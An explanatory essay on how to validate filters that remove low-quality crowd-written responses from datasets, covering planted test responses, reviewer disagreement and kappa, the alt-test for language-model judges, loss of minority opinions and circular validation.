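A filter that removes an honest response as machine-written has made a mistake, even if nobody finds out, because the worker either used a chatbot or did not. It is harder to test a filter that judges whether a response is worth keeping, because two people can disagree about that without either being wrong.

The answer to "Is chocolate poisonous to dogs?" is yes, so a developer can write 50 right responses and 50 wrong ones, mix them into the collection and run the filter. If the filter removes 45 of the wrong ones and five of the right ones, its precision and recall on the planted responses are both 90%. The developer can't run this test on the question about the neighbour's barking dog, because it has no correct answer to mark responses against.

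Facts can be slow to check too. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied PRISM, a dataset in which crowd workers described what they want from AI and then talked to chatbots. The researchers checked factual claims in a sample of 50 conversations, spending at most 30 minutes on each claim. If they found no reputable source in that time, they treated the claim as probably unsubstantiated.

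### Is validation impossible?

A sceptic could argue that nobody can validate a filter for opinions, because the developer would have to know which responses are bad. The only evidence for that is what other people think of the opinions, and people can disagree without any of them being wrong.

Several kinds of bad response can be identified even when a prompt has no correct answer. A developer can detect a response that copies the prompt by comparing the two texts, and anyone can confirm that "My sister has two cats" is off topic for a prompt about a barking dog. "Good nice good" is slightly harder to judge because somebody might conceivably mean it. A developer can usually tell from the worker's other answers, since a person who writes the same three words for every prompt isn't answering any of them.

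People can disagree without any of them being wrong, which *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) calls task indeterminacy. But this affects only the responses that reasonable reviewers would disagree about, which may be a small part of the collection.

A developer can compare two filters without being certain about every response. If several panels of reviewers put one filter's precision between 50% and 80% and another's between 20% and 30%, the first filter is more precise whichever panel is right.

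The sceptic is still right about sincere disagreement, because no one can tell from the text alone whether "Call the police" was a considered answer. The developer has to decide what the dataset is for before testing anything, because that determines whether a considered but unusual answer belongs in it.

### One filter, two panels

Suppose a filter removes 100 of 1,000 responses, and two panels of reviewers read all 1,000. The removed responses include 30 that Panel A calls bad but Panel B accepts as sincere.

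| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses among the 100 removed | 80 | 50 |
| Bad responses among all 1,000 | 120 | 90 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.56 |

If the two panels disagree only on those 30 responses, their raw agreement is 97% and their kappa is 0.84, which researchers usually call strong. But the filter removed all 30, and among the removed responses raw agreement is only 70% and kappa is 0.40. Developers should therefore measure agreement on the removed responses separately, because the panels' verdicts on them determine the filter's precision.

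The reviewers' form can create a gap like this even between panels with the same views. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace differences between human ratings to three causes. People interpret the task differently, they have lapses of attention, and the form may force them to pick one option when they find several reasonable. The formal model is

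recorded choices = F × E × considered views

where the considered views are the shares of people who find each set of options reasonable, E contains the probabilities of each kind of error, and F contains the probabilities of each forced choice.

Suppose reviewers make no errors, and 40% think the response "Call the police" should be kept, 10% think it should be removed, and 50% find either decision reasonable. If the last group splits evenly, 65% vote to keep it. If the instructions are to remove a response when in doubt, only 40% vote to keep it, so the majority verdict reverses even though nobody has changed their mind. If reviewers could instead tick every decision they found reasonable, 90% would tick "keep" under either instruction.

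Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity, using human labels on online comments. The judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected when a comment could have more than one reasonable rating. They assume that all raters make errors at the same rate, which is unlikely in a crowd that includes spammers.

### Planted responses and blind re-review

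Developers can also plant bad responses in a dataset of opinions, provided that anyone can check the faults. If a filter catches all 50 planted responses that merely copy the prompt, its recall for such copies is probably at least 94%. Its recall for the bad responses that workers actually write may be very different. For example, a filter that catches all spam and 20% of off-topic text has a recall of 60% on a planted set with equal numbers of each. If spam makes up only a tenth of the bad responses in a real collection and the rest are off topic, its recall there is 28%. The tests with simulated trolls and randomly mismatched statements, described earlier, have the same weakness.

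A developer can measure how often a filter wrongly rejects good responses by planting some in the data. Inventing minority opinions for this purpose means guessing at how other people think, so it is better to take those opinions from interviews in which people explained their views at length.

The developer can test the filter on the responses workers submitted by mixing removed and kept ones, hiding the filter's decisions, and having people judge them again. Reading all 100 removed responses gives the precision according to that panel. Estimating recall also requires a sample of the kept responses. Suppose Panel A judges 80 of the removed responses bad, then reads 100 of the 900 kept responses and finds four bad ones. The best estimate is that 36 of the 900 are bad, which gives a recall of 80 / (80 + 36), or 0.69. But four in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%, so the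 recall could be as low as 0.47 or as high as 0.89. If the panel read 400 kept responses and found 16 bad ones, the range would shrink to roughly 0.58 to 0.79. The extra reading would take each reviewer another two and a half hours at 30 seconds per response.

Agreement can rise sharply if reviewers discuss responses before recording their verdicts. In a 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts, OpenAI's researchers compared pairs of summaries and agreed 65% to 80% of the time, depending on how difficult the comparison was. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have corrected some mistakes, but a developer who sees only the 95% can't tell how many verdicts were close.

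### Comparison with a left-out annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators. Their alt-test needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items. It has five steps:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out.
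3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Call these rates ρ(model) and ρ(person). A tie counts towards both.
4. Test whether ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(person) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost, and was 0.1 for comparisons with crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
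5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose two of three reviewers keep "Call the police", and so does the filter. When the developer leaves out the reviewer who rejected it, the filter agrees with both remaining reviewers, and the reviewer left out agrees with neither. When the developer leaves out one of the others, the remaining two disagree, so the filter and the reviewer left out tie. A filter that always follows the majority therefore never scores lower than the reviewer left out. Calderon and colleagues prove that the majority vote is the ideal judge under this scoring, which makes the basic test unsuitable for protecting unusual opinions. They offer a modified version for subjective tasks.

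The study tested six language models on ten datasets of human annotations. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations, much as annotators do when labeling data for a reward model. In the dataset closest to text filtering, 13 people rated the quality of prompts, some of them human-written. GPT-4o-mini won against 92% of those annotators and Gemini 1.5 Pro against only 8%, so one model passing doesn't justify trusting another.

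A pass can also mean very little when bad responses are rare. Suppose three experts agree about all 100 responses and reject ten of them. A filter that removes nothing has a ρ of 0.90, compared with 1.00 for each expert. The gap of 0.10 is significantly smaller than an allowance (ε) of 0.2, so the filter passes despite catching no bad responses. Calderon and colleagues provide an adjustment for unbalanced labels, and a developer who reports recall alongside the test result would notice the problem.

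Crowdsourcing projects rarely have a panel that has judged all the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) works without one by testing whether agreement within a mixed panel of people and a model is no worse than within an all-human panel. Around 100 items are often enough. The paper acknowledges that the test can't detect errors the model shares with people, and that a pass is no evidence of useful labels when the people hardly agree with each other. Another version of the test checks groups of annotators separately.

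*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui et al., 2026) adds a second check to the alt-test. The team wanted a model to sort comments on student essays by type, and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed the alt-test on 100 comments, with a kappa of 0.78 against human annotators. They then used a set of 400 to check that the model's labels led to the same conclusions as human labels. A developer could test a filter in the same way, by comparing the range of opinions it leaves in the dataset with the range that manual review leaves.

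### Reliability beyond agreement scores

A low agreement score can have several causes, so *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) proposes further measurements and applies them to nine existing collections of labels.

One of these is how much the verdicts on each item vary. For categories, they use an index that runs from 0, when everyone chooses the same one, to 1, when the choices are evenly spread. If a share p of reviewers keeps a response and the rest reject it, the index is 4p(1 − p). A response that nine out of ten reviewers keep scores 0.36, and one that splits them in half scores 1. Unlike an average, this identifies the responses that reviewers disagree about.

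Inel and colleagues also calculate how many raters a task needs. For each group size from three upward, the software draws random groups of raters per item and recalculates the agreement 100 times. The smallest group size at which the result hardly varies is large enough. Adding raters makes the score more stable but doesn't make the guidelines clearer.

Finally, the team recommends repeating the whole collection later, with similar or different people. This is probably their most useful proposal for testing a filter. If a new panel splits over the same responses in the same proportions, carelessness is unlikely to be causing the disagreement. Both panels could still have misread the guidelines in the same way, so it helps to recruit the second one from somewhere else.

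### Asking the authors

The workers who wrote the removed responses know things about them that no reviewer does. In *VariErr NLI*, annotators withdrew about 15% of their own labels when they reread their reasons. A developer could show workers a mix of their kept and removed responses, ask what they meant by each, and pay them regardless of their answers, though some may have changed their minds since responding.

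People sometimes rate the same text inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 44 cases in PRISM in which one person rated the same model's identical reply to an identical prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search included only differences of at least 15 points, so the 44 cases don't show how common such inconsistencies are.

Participants' later behaviour is another source of evidence. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) links what 1,396 PRISM participants wanted from AI to their ratings of 29,347 model replies. A developer could use the same link to test a filter. If the removed responses were careless, they should predict participants' later ratings less well than the kept responses do. This would be more informative about the removed responses as a group than about any one person, because someone who sincerely asks for short replies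 may still rate long ones highly.

### Checking whose responses disappear

Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses express the majority opinion and 100 express a minority one. A filter removes 5% of the majority's responses and 40% of the minority's. That leaves 855 and 60, so the minority's share falls from 10% to 60/915, or 6.6%. The filter has removed only 8.5% of the dataset, but the minority has lost about a third of its share. Removing 85 responses at random would have left the share at about 10%. Applying a second filter with the same removal rates would reduce it further, to 4.2%.

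Unequal removal is a reason for somebody to read the removed responses, but it doesn't prove that the filter is wrong. If 40% of the minority's responses were copied from a campaign website, for example, removing them may be justified.

Rules about workers can have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues also removed workers who too often marked an outcome as impossible to explain. This removes people who are avoiding work, but it may also remove those who honestly find many outcomes absurd.

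To compare removal rates, somebody first has to decide which opinion each response expresses, and the PRISM analysis shows how difficult this is with crowd workers' writing. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used 1,500 answers, averaging about 40 words, to a question about how an AI should behave. One researcher coded all of them for about 50 values, another person independently coded a tenth, and a language model coded the full set. On the shared sample, kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between human and model. The two people seemed to disagree because they interpreted codes such as "customisation" differently but consistently. The main coder had seen the model's results before the final pass, which may have raised their agreement with it.

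Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%. Some requests conflicted, with 131 participants wanting the AI to seem human and 76 wanting it not to. If a filter removed 5% of the first group's answers and 40% of the second's, the second group's share of the two groups' answers would fall from 37% to 27%.

Counting how often each value appears before and after filtering would miss some losses. Some people who asked for truthfulness wanted expert consensus, while others wanted facts even if they were unpopular. A filter could remove most of one group's answers and leave the overall share for truthfulness almost unchanged. One participant, objecting to warnings and refusals, explained that a book about suicide methods had reduced their suicidal thoughts. A filter for harmful content might well remove that answer, although it is a considered reply to the question.

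### Circular validation

A validation is circular if the reference judgements come from the filter or from a model trained on data the filter selected. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project is a rare example in which people wrote the filtered texts. Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post. The team removed summaries that began with words such as "Edit" or "Update", those with certain levels of profanity, and those with fewer than 24 or more than 48 tokens. This left 123,169 of 287,790 posts.

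The team set the length limits partly for convenience, because it wanted human summaries about as long as its models' summaries. It had also noticed that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. Later, it scored the removed summaries with its own reward model, and they averaged more than 0.5 points lower than the ones it kept. Even if the scores are accurate, a gap of 0.5 under the Bradley–Terry model means that people would prefer the removed summary about 38% of the time.

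The reward model was not an independent check on the filter, because the team built it from a language model first trained on the summaries that passed. That training included nothing like a 15-token summary. The team then trained the reward model on people's choices between summaries, so its scores are some evidence of what people prefer. But if those people tended to favour longer summaries, it would score short ones low for their length alone.

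An independent check would have been cheap because the team already employed people to compare summaries. If the true rate is 62%, about 70 blind comparisons between removed and kept summaries would put the expected result two standard errors above an even split.

Circularity can be less obvious than this. In PrefCleanBench, GPT-4o both cleaned some of the data and judged the results. Solomon and colleagues judged each way of filtering annotators by whether the remaining labels correlated better with automatic measures such as ROUGE. Removing slow annotators only lowered the correlation. That could mean that slow annotators are careful, or just that their judgments are closer to the automatic scores. If researchers then use labels filtered this way to evaluate the same measures, the measures will look better than they are.

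### Training on the filtered data

Developers can also train one model on the full dataset and another on the filtered one, and have people compare the results. This tests whether the filter is useful for training, but it doesn't show that the removed responses were bad. In one test, Ju and colleagues' filter removed only troll data and still made the classifier worse.

Plausible filters often fail this test. In the summarisation project, most attempts to filter preference labels made the reward model less accurate. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the workers who agreed least with others didn't help either. *LC-Score* (2023) found something similar without training a model. Its 26 Mechanical Turk workers compared texts by difficulty, and removing those with low agreement didn't make the combined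 ranking more reliable at any cut-off tried. Both results concern labels, so they may not apply to crowd-written demonstrations.

A fair training test needs the two controls that PrefCleanBench lacked: random removal of the same number of responses, and repeated training runs. When the responses are opinions, the developer should recruit judges who hold the minority view as well as the majority one. If 90% of the judges share the majority opinion, a model may get better ratings because it has lost the minority's answers.

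### Comparing filters on the same responses

No published study appears to apply manual review, lexical similarity and corpus association to the same crowd-written responses and compare the results. Zhao and colleagues used manual and automatic filters together, but their aim was to build a dataset, not to compare the filters. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2024), a survey of the field, observes that automatic measures are usually tied to particular applications and types of answer, which may help explain the gap.

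*A Study of Incorrect Paraphrases in Crowdsourced User Utterances* (Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard, Benatallah and colleagues, 2019) is probably the closest work. It presents a dataset of sentences that crowd workers reworded to help train chatbots, annotated for common faults, and tests how well existing tools detect each type. Reviewers can check a paraphrase against the original sentence, whose meaning it has to keep, but they have no equivalent reference for an opinion.

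A direct comparison would need responses to factual questions, requests for demonstrations and questions of opinion, with some bad responses planted among them. Two panels with different backgrounds would judge the responses without knowing which ones each filter had removed. The researchers would set each filter's threshold on separate data so that all filters removed the same number of responses, and would include random removal as a baseline. Separate reviewers would do the manual filtering so that neither panel judged its own decisions.

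Fixing the number of removals also saves a lot of reading. Suppose a lexical filter and an association filter each remove 100 responses, with 60 in common. A panel only has to read the 80 responses that just one filter removed. If it judges 25 of the lexical filter's 40 to be bad, and 10 of the association filter's 40, the lexical filter has caught 15 more bad responses. Its precision is therefore 15 percentage points higher, and its recall is also higher, however many bad responses both filters missed. If the other panel ranks the filters the same way, the choice between them doesn't depend on whose judgement the developer uses. If it reverses the ranking, the developer can read the 80 responses in less than an hour to see exactly what the panels disagree about.
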